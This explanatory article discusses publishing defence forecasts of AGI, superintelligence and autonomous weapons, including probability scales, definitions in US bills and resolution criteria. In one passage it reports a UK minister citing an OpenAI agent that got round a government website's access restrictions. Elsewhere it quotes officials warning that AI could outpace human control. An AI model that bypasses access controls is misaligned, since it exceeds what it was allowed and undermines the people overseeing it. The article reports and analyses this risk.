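# Government publication of defence forecasts on AGI, superintelligence and autonomous weapons

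## What a published defence forecast is

A defence forecast is a statement by a defence ministry or its analysts that gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. Intelligence analysts have long written such statements about wars, coups and missile programmes, mostly for readers with security clearances. Legislators in Britain and the United States now ask for similar statements about artificial intelligence. The events that matter most are the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the arrival of superintelligence, and the use in war of autonomous weapons or of software that issues orders without a person approving each one. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. A ministry can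 publish its forecasts of these events, keep them secret, or show them only to selected legislators, and people disagree about which it should do.

US law requires the Pentagon to publish an unclassified report on the forecast path towards AGI by 31 January 2027, even though President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails on AI, as the Associated Press noted in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). British officials have given much stronger warnings. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing the point where it could build its own successors without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes him calling this "a dangerous tipping point". Burnham was drawing on a letter of 29 November from the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced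 models. According to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he read out its conclusion that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI "could" advance faster than people's ability to control it. On 5 December the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, Blaise Metreweli, spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement", according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control*. None of these British warnings includes a percentage or a date more specific than "imminent".

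Ministers had adopted this approach a year earlier. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government had carried out a risk assessment on superintelligent AI and national security. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied on 7 November for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reprints her reply from the parliamentary record. After noting "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, she wrote that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". The rest of the reply describes the work of the AI Security Institute. She gave no date or probability and did not say whether a risk assessment had been carried out. The "must be taken seriously" sentence appears again in Parallel Parliament, in an answer of 12 November about legal powers and in an answer about risks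 on the page for 17 December.

The minister is right that experts disagree. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 recorded disagreement over when, "if ever", AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. But a probability can express that doubt, and an analyst who finds the arguments evenly balanced can write 50 per cent.

### Forecast, scenario, worst case, target, plan

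On 3 February 2026 Baroness Berger asked the government when it thought superintelligence would come (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Leong, for the government, said that "some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030", without naming them. Baroness Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge" in the next couple of years, which turned a possibility into an expectation. A few minutes later Lord Ranger told the House that most experts put the event between 2040 and 2045, if it happens at all. Lord Markham then asked whether Britain's best minds were preparing the country's own forecast, and when the House would see it. The minister instead cited £2 billion on AI projects and £500 million of investment in a Sovereign AI Unit.

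In that debate, 2030 was cited both as the date by which some experts thought AI could overtake people and as the date by which the government meant to equip 10 million people with AI skills. The skills figure is a target, which states what the government wants to achieve. If only six million people have the skills in 2030, ministers will have missed their target, but nobody will have learned much about how well they predict the future.

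Lord Leong's spending figures belong to a plan, which commits money and people to a course of action. The Ministry of Defence also has plans, including a £200 million AI investment fund with associated initiatives. UK Parliament's *Defence* (2026), a written answer of August, attributed £7.2 million of that to activity already committed. Whoever chose the £200 million figure presumably had some belief about what AI would be able to do for the armed forces and by when, but a plan can rest on such a belief for years without anyone writing it down.

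A scenario describes a possible future, and it has no probability unless its writers state one. The Ministry of Defence's best-known scenarios are in *Global Strategic Trends* (2024), the seventh edition of a series that looks out to 2055. *Global Strategic Trends* starts from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible". It describes five routes to a different world order, each with a list of watchpoints, meaning developments that would suggest the world was taking that route. In one of them, China builds a Eurasian bloc and reunifies with Taiwan. Russian victory in Ukraine is among the watchpoints for that route, though the ministry adds that the scenario does not depend on it. When the document came out, the UK Defence Journal (2024) led its report with the future in which Russia wins and China leads. The journal called this future possible, but a hurried reader could still take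 it for what the ministry expects.

The same publication also contains assessments. It says that the balance of power "will almost certainly change", and it expects fossil fuel use to peak before 2055, which is close to a forecast. It is vaguer on AI, saying that growth in automation and AI, along with sensors and data, "will have an impact on virtually every area of human endeavour and lifestyle". It is hard to think of a future that would prove this wrong. The series has not always avoided probabilities. In an early edition, DCDC, the ministry's centre for concepts and doctrine, presented a range of outcomes "derived from probability assessments".

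The worst case is the scenario most often mistaken for a prediction. Planners use it to decide how much to prepare for, much as engineers build a sea wall for a flood they do not expect this year. A paper the British government published in October 2023, before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could threaten human existence. City AM's *No10*, a news report of the time, said that experts in the Government Office for Science considered this "highly unlikely". The two statements are compatible, because failing to rule something out does not assign it a probability. The office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets standards for government analysts. Its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the official scale, on which "highly unlikely" means a chance of roughly 10 to 20 per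 cent. The scientists probably did not mean that the end of humanity was that likely.

Real forecasts have to be found outside government. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was, by personal estimate, above 10 per cent. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported the remark. The estimate specifies an event, a period and a lower limit on the probability, but it could not be scored if the event happened, because no one would be alive to do so.

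### The parts of a complete forecast

Two invented sentences show what a ministry would have to add to its usual prose. The first is in the familiar style:

> AI may transform warfare in coming decades.

The second has a made-up percentage:

> There is a 30 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2030, a state other than the United Kingdom will have used in combat a command system that assigns targets to its forces without a person approving each assignment.

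No outcome could prove the first sentence wrong. "May" fits any probability from 1 to 99 per cent, "transform" has no test, and "coming decades" has no end date. The second sentence specifies an event and a date, and it excludes Britain because the ministry would itself influence the outcome there.

A defence forecast needs resolution criteria, a written test for deciding later whether the event happened. For example, if an officer clicks "approve" on two hundred targets an hour, the criteria must settle in advance whether that counts as a person approving each one. They must also specify whose statements count as evidence, such as an admission by the state concerned or a finding by United Nations investigators, and how long after the deadline the evidence may arrive. Defence forecasts are hard to resolve because states hide what their command systems do. Even a carefully worded forecast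 may reach its date with nobody outside a few headquarters able to say whether it came true.

A forecast also gives a probability, which British analysts usually express as a word from a fixed scale because they fear that a figure such as 55 per cent looks more precise than their evidence allows. One outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong, whether it was given in words or figures. The event in the invented example could happen without the forecast being wrong, since events with a 30 per cent chance happen three times in ten. Only a series of forecasts can show whether events that a ministry gives a 30 per cent chance happen about that often, which is one reason why regular publication is worth much more than a single published number.

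Analytic confidence describes how good the evidence behind a probability is, though people often confuse it with the probability itself. Two analysts may both write 30 per cent, one after studying a hundred similar cases and the other on a hunch, and a single new report could change the second figure a lot. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low based on the information they have, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The last criterion alone would make it hard to rate confidence in a forecast of AGI above "low". In the sentence that Burnham read out from the AI Security Institute's letter, "highly uncertain" is a frank statement of low confidence, but the only probability it qualifies is the word "could".

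The last two parts are the reasons for the estimate and the developments that would raise or lower it. The reasons let outsiders dispute a step in the argument, not only the estimate. Listing the developments also lets them check, a year later, whether the forecaster paid attention to them.

Most of this is already British practice. PHIA (2025) tells analysts in its *Common Analytical Standards* that their judgements should be falsifiable, "containing a hypothesis, verbal probability, and timeframe". Analysts should also separate evidence from assumption, look for indicators that would alter their uncertainty, and explain any change from previously published judgements. According to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, these standards apply to everyone in the government's intelligence analysis profession who assesses material from all sources.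 Baroness Lloyd's sentence would not meet them. It doesn't have to, since a parliamentary answer is not an intelligence assessment, but the government does employ people trained to write falsifiable judgements.

### Who would write it, and who reads such work now

Within the Ministry of Defence, the obvious candidates to write such forecasts are the staff of Defence Intelligence, the ministry's intelligence arm. Defence Intelligence tweeted President Putin's invasion plan the week before Russian forces entered Ukraine, then issued regular public assessments of the war using the fixed probability words, as its *communicating probability* explains. Its staff are strongest on what other states are doing, but the arrival of AGI depends heavily on what a few companies are doing and on technical questions that military intelligence analysts do not usually study.

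Those questions fall more naturally to scientific advisers. The Chief of the Defence Staff, who heads the armed forces, has a monthly tutorial with the ministry's chief scientific adviser, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026), a talk given to technology companies that June. The speech shows how a planner handles the future without a forecast. The speaker proposed to "put the debate about predictions to one side", and then cited a trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system can complete at a set success rate. The speaker said that the time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every four or five months, and told the audience they could imagine what models might do "in a year or two". Two years at that pace would multiply the time horizon by somewhere between 28 and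 64. This is at least part of a prediction, but the speaker did not say how likely the trend was to continue.

The Foresight Team in the Military Strategic Headquarters looks furthest ahead, in *Global Strategic Trends*. Colleagues in the same organisation work on how Britain might fight over the next 15 years and on military problems of the next five, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures and Force Design*. For the seventh edition of *Global Strategic Trends*, the team drew on more than 60 research papers and 47 academic institutions. But editions have come out only about every three and a half years, from the first in 2003 to the seventh in 2024, and the Chief of the Defence Staff wants assumptions about AI updated every six months. If the experts whom Lord Leong cited are right about 2030, superintelligence is also a problem for the next five years, and a study of the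 world in 2055 seems poorly suited to forecasting it.

Most readers of this work are officials. The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* page lists its readers as people who make long-term plans and policies in the ministry and wider government. The Foresight Team also writes for allies, and keeps the text at the lowest possible classification so that more people can use it. Intelligence assessments go mainly to ministers, officials and commanders, whom analysts call customers. The public sees the futures work in full, but only the parts of the intelligence work that the government chooses to release.

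### Classification, and sources and methods

Governments classify documents by the harm their release would do. Britain has three levels: Official, Secret and Top Secret. The United States marks sensitive material Confidential, Secret or Top Secret and calls the rest unclassified. American reports to Congress often have an unclassified main text and a classified annex that only people with security clearance may read.

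Governments usually keep intelligence assessments secret to protect sources and methods, such as the name of an agent, the telephone that a service is tapping, or how sharp a satellite's pictures are. An assessment's conclusions can reveal these. If it mentions a decision that six people took in a closed room, the other side will suspect those six people. Governments also want to hide their own abilities. In February 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard declined to give the full scope of a cyber defence project that uses AI. He said that releasing it could harm national security by "revealing sensitive details about current or emerging systems" (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Warfare*, 2026).

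Both reasons apply more to some parts of a forecast than to others. The event, the date and the resolution criteria are hardly secret, because anybody could have written them. The reasoning behind the estimate is dangerous to publish when it rests on intelligence, but PHIA already has analysts keep a fully referenced version of each assessment for audit, so a version without the references is easy to produce. The list of things that would change the estimate is more awkward to publish than it looks, because a rival could learn from it what to hide. A steady probability reveals very little, but a sudden change may reveal a good deal. If a ministry moved from 20 to 60 per cent in a month when nothing had happened in public, foreign governments would conclude that it had learned something and start to wonder who its source was.

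## Defining AGI, superintelligence and autonomous command

A ministry's probability of AGI could also jump from 20 to 60 per cent without any new evidence, because somebody had changed the definition. Every system that meets a strict definition also meets a looser version of it, so AGI is always at least as probable under the looser version. Suppose that one ministry gives AGI a 60 per cent chance by 2030 and an allied ministry gives it 15 per cent. The two ministries may not disagree about anything if the first means a machine that does most desk work as well as an average clerk and the second means a machine that outdoes specialists in every field.

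Vague definitions also let speakers change the subject without noticing. Baroness Berger had asked about superintelligence, but Lord Leong gave 2030 as the date for AI exceeding "human capabilities", without saying which capabilities, or whose. A machine can exceed most people at one task without being superintelligent, as pocket calculators did at arithmetic fifty years ago.

### Three American texts on AGI

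Senator Mike Rounds defined AGI in a July 2025 bill to set up an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) covers systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", and contrasts them with narrow systems built for specific tasks. The word "potential" makes it unclear whether a system must already match people at most cognitive tasks to qualify. An enthusiastic official could argue that a model qualifies because one more round of training would close the remaining gaps, while a sceptic could reply that a model has only the abilities it has shown.

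"Most" is harder still to define, because it needs a list of tasks and a way of weighting them. A system that equals people at 60 out of 100 kinds of mental work would pass if every kind counted the same, but it would fail if they were weighted by the hours people spend on them and the other 40 took up 70 per cent of those hours. The bill also doesn't specify whether the human in the comparison is an average adult or a trained professional, and that choice alone could move a forecast by years.

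Congress created the committee in December 2025, in section 1535 of the annual defence authorisation act, under the new name "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" and without the earlier definition of AGI. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that says it helped shape both chambers' versions, reports that the final text combined a Senate section with a House one. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), uses the term "artificial general intelligence" four times but does not define it. Its list of definitions covers "artificial intelligence", for which it points to an earlier act, and "innovation ecosystem", meaning a regional network of companies, universities and government bodies.

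The omission has some merit, because a definition written into law in 2025 might have been outdated by 2027, and a planning committee can start work without one. But the committee must publish by the end of January, and its members then have to choose a definition themselves or avoid relying on one. The nearest thing to a threshold in the law is a phrase about systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. The best models of 2026 already qualify if "existing" means existing in December 2025, but no real system ever can if it means existing on the day somebody reads the law.

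Representative Pat Harrigan tried again in June 2026 with an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) defines AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". These domains include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyber offence, model autonomy, persuasion, research and development, and self-improvement. The House passed its version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version.

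The amendment's wording improves on Rounds's by using a human expert as the benchmark and naming fields that matter to a defence ministry. But some of those fields, such as operating as an autonomous model, have no human experts. "Self-improvement" could mean doing an AI researcher's job, which some people do well, or it could mean a system rewriting itself, which no person has done. The fields also seem to have been chosen more for danger than for generality. A system that excelled in all of them but couldn't run a supply depot would arguably count as AGI under this definition.

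Secrecy also makes public forecasts hard to check. Governments have good reason not to publish tests of how well a model designs nerve agents, so the public would largely have to take the ministry's word on whether a forecast that used Harrigan's definition had come true. The amendment would also have the Pentagon keep "an internal set of definitions" for different tiers of AGI. Tiers are a good idea, since each could have its own probability and nobody would need to agree on a single threshold. But if the definitions stayed internal, the public would not know what a published 40 per cent chance of "tier two by 2029" meant.

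### A late-2026 system against the three texts

A system with roughly the abilities of the strongest models of late 2026 can prove major theorems and complete software tasks on its own that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. It falls short on open-ended work that has no predefined standard for a good answer, such as deciding which question a research team should take up next.

This system probably meets Rounds's definition as written. It is clearly not narrow in his sense, and because the definition includes the word "potential", many of the system's present weaknesses don't disqualify it. Without that word, whether it qualified would depend on how much mental work is open-ended. Much professional work is open-ended when measured in hours, so the system might well fail.

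The system probably fails Harrigan's definition on research and development. Proving a theorem is research, but only the part that comes after somebody has posed the problem. If the definition requires expert-level performance in all the listed fields, even expert-level results in cyber offence would not be enough. A lawyer could still argue that the test is "a wide variety of domains" and that the list only gives examples.

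Section 1535 does not settle whether the system is AGI, although an official could safely write that the system "approaches" AGI. The Pentagon could therefore tell Congress in January either that AGI has arrived or that it is some way off, and support either statement with wording that members of Congress have proposed. Even without any disagreement about the technology, the probability of AGI by 2030 might be close to 100 per cent under Rounds's text and far lower under Harrigan's.

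### Superintelligence and "super intelligence"

The late-2026 system falls well short of superintelligence as researchers usually define it. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 sets a lower threshold. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban systems that are cognitively superior to humans in most domains or that could threaten or displace the federal government.

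The first half of this definition is very close to Rounds's definition of AGI. A machine somewhat better than people at most mental tasks would be AGI under his bill and superintelligence under this definition, so the same event could have two names and, if forecasters were careless, two dates. The second half concerns power, so a system that was very good at breaking into government networks but mediocre at everything else might meet it. It is also hard to see how anyone could confirm that a system could displace the government before it tried to.

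The US government has since made the word "superintelligence" much harder to use by applying it to AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing law. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that meaning is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, which seems broad enough to include a spam filter.

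The armed services adopted the term in October. *A ‘super’ rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) quotes a Navy memo that applies it to "strategic assessments" and "congressional reports", the kinds of document in which a forecast would appear. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office (*Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, The Vanguard USA), though the office's programmes carried on as before. Its head, Cameron Stanley, promised to harness "sovereign Super Intelligence" (*DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, ExecutiveGov).

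Academics objected to the new name. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* cites Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, for the view that the term "exaggerates the current capacities of AI". An invented sentence shows what it could do to a forecast:

> There is a 95 per cent chance that every US combatant command will rely on super intelligence by the end of 2028.

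Under the order's definition, this means only that the commands will rely on some kind of AI software, and 95 per cent is if anything too low. A newspaper reader in London or an intelligence analyst in Beijing could apply another recognised meaning of the term and conclude that machines far cleverer than any general will be helping to run American forces within about two years.

The renaming could also make a real warning harder to recognise. Suppose a Pentagon analyst comes to believe there is a one in five chance of superintelligence, in the older sense, by 2032. The analyst cannot simply call it "super intelligence", because the department already has a Super Intelligence Office. The warning would need another term, which few readers would recognise.

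The official meaning is also unsettled. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, ending in late November, to propose a new legal definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order does not specify whether the proposal will become public, and that only Congress can change the definition in statute. But the order allows a later presidential action to replace the definition used in the order itself. A forecast of "super intelligence by 2030" might then come true because the definition had changed. A ministry can guard against this by printing the full definition beside the probability and keeping that definition fixed until the forecast resolves.

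The Pentagon has one way to avoid the confusion in the January report, which is to keep Congress's term for AGI. It can do this because the Navy memo allows existing statutes to keep their wording, and the order replaces "artificial intelligence" without mentioning "artificial general intelligence". The Pentagon will still have to define the term.

British ministers have caused a similar problem without issuing an order. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a press conference in west London that "we cross the threshold into the age of superintelligence". LBC's *AI minister insists humans must remain in control of machines* quotes no definition from him. His main example was an OpenAI agent in Australia that got round the access restrictions on a government website while looking for information about public spending on medicines. That is a good reason to worry about cyber defences, but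 a fairly ordinary agent could do it without being better than the best people at nearly everything.

If the Ministry of Defence now published a 25 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2035, readers could fairly ask how Britain had already crossed the threshold of an age that would probably not begin for another nine years. Even if the forecast were sound, some would conclude that the analysts were playing down a danger the minister had admitted, and others that the minister had made it up.

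### Degrees of autonomy

Forecasts about weapons have a different weakness. People mostly agree on what a drone is, but they use "autonomous" for systems with very different levels of human control. A forecast is more useful if it specifies what a person still has to do before an attack happens or an order goes out.

| Degree | In a weapon | In a command system |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Software points out possible targets; a person chooses one and fires | Software suggests options; a commander writes the order |
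| Approval | The weapon finds a target and waits for a person's consent | Software drafts each order and sends it once a person approves |
| Veto | The weapon attacks unless a person stops it in time | Software sends orders unless a person stops them in time |
| Unsupervised | The weapon attacks with nobody able to intervene | Software issues orders with nobody able to intervene |

A system is autonomous if it can act without human approval, even if an officer is watching and can stop it, because an officer who only watches has not approved anything. A military can have autonomous weapons without autonomous command, or the reverse, and Harrigan's amendment sensibly lists them as separate things to watch for in rival forces.

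Official language tends to blur this boundary. In AGORA's copy, section 1535 has the committee consider "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical, policy or other controls. An override is a veto, and a command system could have one and still issue thousands of orders that nobody approved. A policy override might be only a written rule that the commander may countermand the software, which is little use if the software issues orders faster than the commander can read them.

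Human approval can also become a formality, as when an officer clicks through two hundred targets an hour. Forecasters who want to predict whether humans will exercise judgement must therefore include a minimum review time or a standard of review in the resolution criteria.

### Possible, tested, authorised, in use

Even with the degree fixed, a weapon has at least four dates that a forecast could be about.

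An autonomous weapon becomes technically possible once someone could build it from existing parts. Nobody announces that date, and outsiders usually work it out afterwards. The weapon counts as tested when it has worked in a trial, though the trial may have been on an empty range in good weather. It is authorised when a government permits its forces to use it in a particular mode, and in use when those forces operate it against an enemy in that mode. The mode matters because an army can own a weapon for years with the automatic setting switched off.

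The dates can come in a different order. A country under invasion may use a weapon before its lawyers have finished reviewing it, and a ministry may authorise a mode that no commander ever turns on. "Autonomous drones by 2028" could refer to any of the four, and an analyst might reasonably assign a 99 per cent probability to one of them and 30 per cent to another.

Budget requests add to the confusion. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a Senate hearing in May 2026 at which Senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon's request would raise the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year. The group's job is to develop and field uncrewed systems in large numbers. A budget request doesn't establish any of the four dates, even though an increase of more than two hundredfold makes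 the weapons sound imminent. At the same hearing Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described a space-based interceptor that could "hopefully" destroy a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch. The word "hopefully" suggests that nobody had yet tested it successfully. Michael also said that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", so the date of authorisation for some weapons may depend on a redraft.

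### Three weapons against the definitions

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target. It is autonomous if it compares its sensor readings with a stored library of radar signals or vehicle shapes and dives when it finds a match, but not if an operator watches its video feed and chooses the target. In a common intermediate case, the operator picks a tank, the radio link fails, and the munition follows that tank until impact. The definition excludes this case because a person selected the target, much as it excludes an ordinary guided missile.

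One aircraft may be able to do all of these, which complicates forecasting. Jamming could make it switch modes in mid-flight, and a journalist who photographs the wreckage can't tell which mode it was in. A forecast that loitering munitions will be "in use" is easy to resolve, but resolving a forecast that they will select their own targets may require software logs that only the attacker holds.

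Missile defence in automatic mode meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. The crew turns the system on, and the software detects incoming missiles, decides which to engage and fires, while the crew keeps a veto. Warships have carried guns that can do this for decades. A forecast that "a state will use an autonomous weapon in combat by 2030" therefore adds little information, and a ministry that gave it a 95 per cent probability would alarm the public about technology that already exists.

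Excluding weapons that only shoot at missiles solves most of this. Michael's interceptor would be a difficult case, because it would have to strike a rocket within 90 seconds of launch, possibly before anyone was sure where the rocket was going. The autonomous "mine-seeking capabilities" that Michael wanted for the Strait of Hormuz would also involve selecting and attacking targets if the machines destroyed the mines they found, though few people who worry about killer robots are thinking of mines. The criteria need to specify whether the target must be a person, or at least something with people in it.

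Automatic missile defence also complicates the definition of command. When several launchers share a network and the software decides which launcher engages which missile, it assigns targets to forces without a person approving each assignment. A forecast that some state will use autonomous command in combat could therefore come true through air defence equipment that nobody would call an autonomous commander.

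Software that assigns targets to a drone swarm is closer to what people fear, but how autonomous it is depends on which decisions people still make. In one version, officers approve a list of forty targets and the software assigns a drone to each. This technically meets the definition of autonomous command because no person approves each pairing, even though people chose every target. In another version, the software builds the list itself from sensor data. If each drone must wait for a pilot's consent before it strikes, the command system is autonomous but the weapons are not.

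Ernst's worry at the hearing was about the two together, with AI choosing the targets and autonomous munitions attacking them. A forecast of that event has to name the kind of target, the missing human step and the date it is about:

> By 31 December 2030, a state other than the United Kingdom will have used software in combat that selected people or crewed vehicles from sensor data and sent drones to attack them, with no person approving each target.

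This definition leaves out missile defence, mine clearance and swarms that work from an approved list. It would still need a ruling on whether one click on a software-generated list of forty targets counts as approving each of them.

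## How defence and intelligence analysts arrive at probabilities

A defence minister might want to know how likely it is that, by the end of 2030, another state will let software pick out people or vehicles and send drones to attack them without anyone approving each target. The answer would pass through several offices and would probably reach the minister as a word, such as "unlikely", even if the analyst had started with a number.

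### From a minister's question to an agreed draft

In the first stage, tasking, the analyst and the customer settle what the assessment has to answer and by when. The UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* expects analysts to refine the request with the customer, and to keep their "analytical integrity" when the customer challenges them. The minister would probably start with a looser question, such as whether killer robots are coming. The analyst would add the deadline, specify that the human step is missing, and ask what the minister has to decide. A minister considering buying more radio jammers, which do little against a drone that needs no radio link, may want an answer for next year as well as for 2030.

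The analyst then gathers evidence. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the Prime Minister and the National Security Council, draws on secret intelligence, the media, think tanks, universities, allies and private companies. For this question the evidence might include drone wreckage, sales brochures and intercepted conversations about whether operators trust the software. Some of it will be misleading, because manufacturers have reason to call weapons autonomous when they aren't, and armies that use autonomous weapons have reason to deny it. American analysts work under *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The standards require them to describe the quality of their sources, including possible deception, and to state any assumption on which their argument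 depends.

A good starting point for the draft is a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. If 20 comparable weapons have passed a realistic trial and armies used 8 of them in war within four years, the analyst would start at 40 per cent. The analyst would then raise the estimate if a current war gives armies a strong reason to do without a radio link, or lower it if the most likely users are short of suitable chips. No rule determines how big these adjustments should be or which weapons belong on the list, so a colleague with a different list could start at 20 per cent.

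Other people then challenge the draft. In the Canadian government unit described in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), one analyst produced each forecast, a manager reviewed it, and other experts and officials usually commented, so the final figure was the organisation's as much as the analyst's. ODNI wants analysts to test other plausible explanations, especially where an improbable event would matter a great deal. For the drones, a challenger might argue that a hidden operator had guided the attacks that looked autonomous.

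Next, the agencies have to agree. In Britain senior officials from across government meet as the Joint Intelligence Committee to review and endorse assessments, most of which the Joint Intelligence Organisation has written. If one agency puts the chance at 10 per cent, another at 30 and a third at 60, the simple average is 33 per cent. Forecasting researchers often average the log-odds instead:

> log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability

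The three forecasts become −2.20, −0.85 and 0.41. Their average is −0.88, which converts back to a probability of about 29 per cent. The two methods differ most when one agency is nearly certain. If the lowest forecast were 1 per cent instead of 10, the simple average would fall only to 30 per cent, but the log-odds pool would fall to 16 per cent. The larger drop is sensible only if the agency at 1 per cent has good evidence.

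Committees can also agree on a probability by argument, which works better than arithmetic when one agency knows something the others don't. But people can also win an argument by rank. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent described how the CIA and its partner agencies agreed their estimates in the 1950s. About twenty experts went over a draft, and the heads of the agencies then revised and approved it. Kent asked who would tell the director of the CIA that a change he had just written was not allowed.

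Both 29 and 33 per cent count as "unlikely" on both the British and American scales, so the averaging method would not affect the wording. The word would also hide that one of the three agencies thought the event more likely than not. ODNI guards against this by requiring analysts to tell the customer about significant differences between agencies.

### Putting the odds into words

Kent wrote the essay because of a misunderstanding in 1951. In an estimate that March, American analysts had called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the text what odds they had in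 mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table in which "almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, "probable" about 75, "chances about even" 50, "probably not" about 30 and "almost certainly not" about 7. They used "possible" only for events they could not put odds on, and they wanted to ban adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", complained that this gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the distinctions however carefully analysts drew them. Kent admitted that the second objection was true, though he deplored it.

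Kent's list of synonyms put "we believe" under "probable" and "could" under "possible". The AI Security Institute's November warning used both terms, so by Kent's list it meant that something was probably possible.

Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary, but the British and American governments now each have one. Defence Intelligence developed the first British yardstick in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and analysts across government use an updated version. The table compares it with the American scale.

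| British term (PHIA) | British range | American term (ODNI) | American range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
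| Likely; probable | About 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

British analysts call a 40 per cent chance a "realistic possibility", while American analysts call it "unlikely". If both governments used these terms to publish the same 40 per cent forecast of autonomous drone attacks, newspapers would report that the allies disagreed. "Realistic possibility" is also the sort of phrase Kent wanted to ban. The British scale has gaps between its terms, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22 per cent has to choose the term for a higher or lower range, and no term covers exactly 50 per cent.

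The American scale has no gaps, but its bands are wide. A ministry could raise its forecast of AGI from 21 to 44 per cent over several years and call it "unlikely" every time. Readers of a published series would think nothing had changed, although the estimate had doubled.

There is some evidence against the official preference for words over figures. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, rounded the percentages given by the best forecasters in an American tournament to the nearest ten points. This made the forecasts less accurate, so the finer distinctions had carried information. Those forecasters were answering questions about the next few months, though, and it is hard to believe that anyone can tell a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2035 from a 33 per cent chance. Even so, a figure marked as approximate would at least distinguish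 a 21 per cent chance from a 44 per cent chance.

Analysts don't always use the official words for probability. A practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief calls the American seven-point scale restrictive and cumbersome, and says that much of the best work happens in emails and phone calls, where nobody uses it.

### Keeping confidence out of the probability

An analyst may think the drone attacks unlikely and also think the evidence poor. If both go into one sentence, such as "we judge with low confidence that this is unlikely", some readers will combine them and conclude that the chance is about even. ODNI therefore bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An invented assessment that follows the rule might read:

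> Another state is unlikely to carry out such attacks by the end of 2030. We have low confidence in this judgement because we rarely learn how operators set the software in combat.

The minister also learns from the second sentence which intelligence would help. In Britain, PHIA similarly has analysts state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it.

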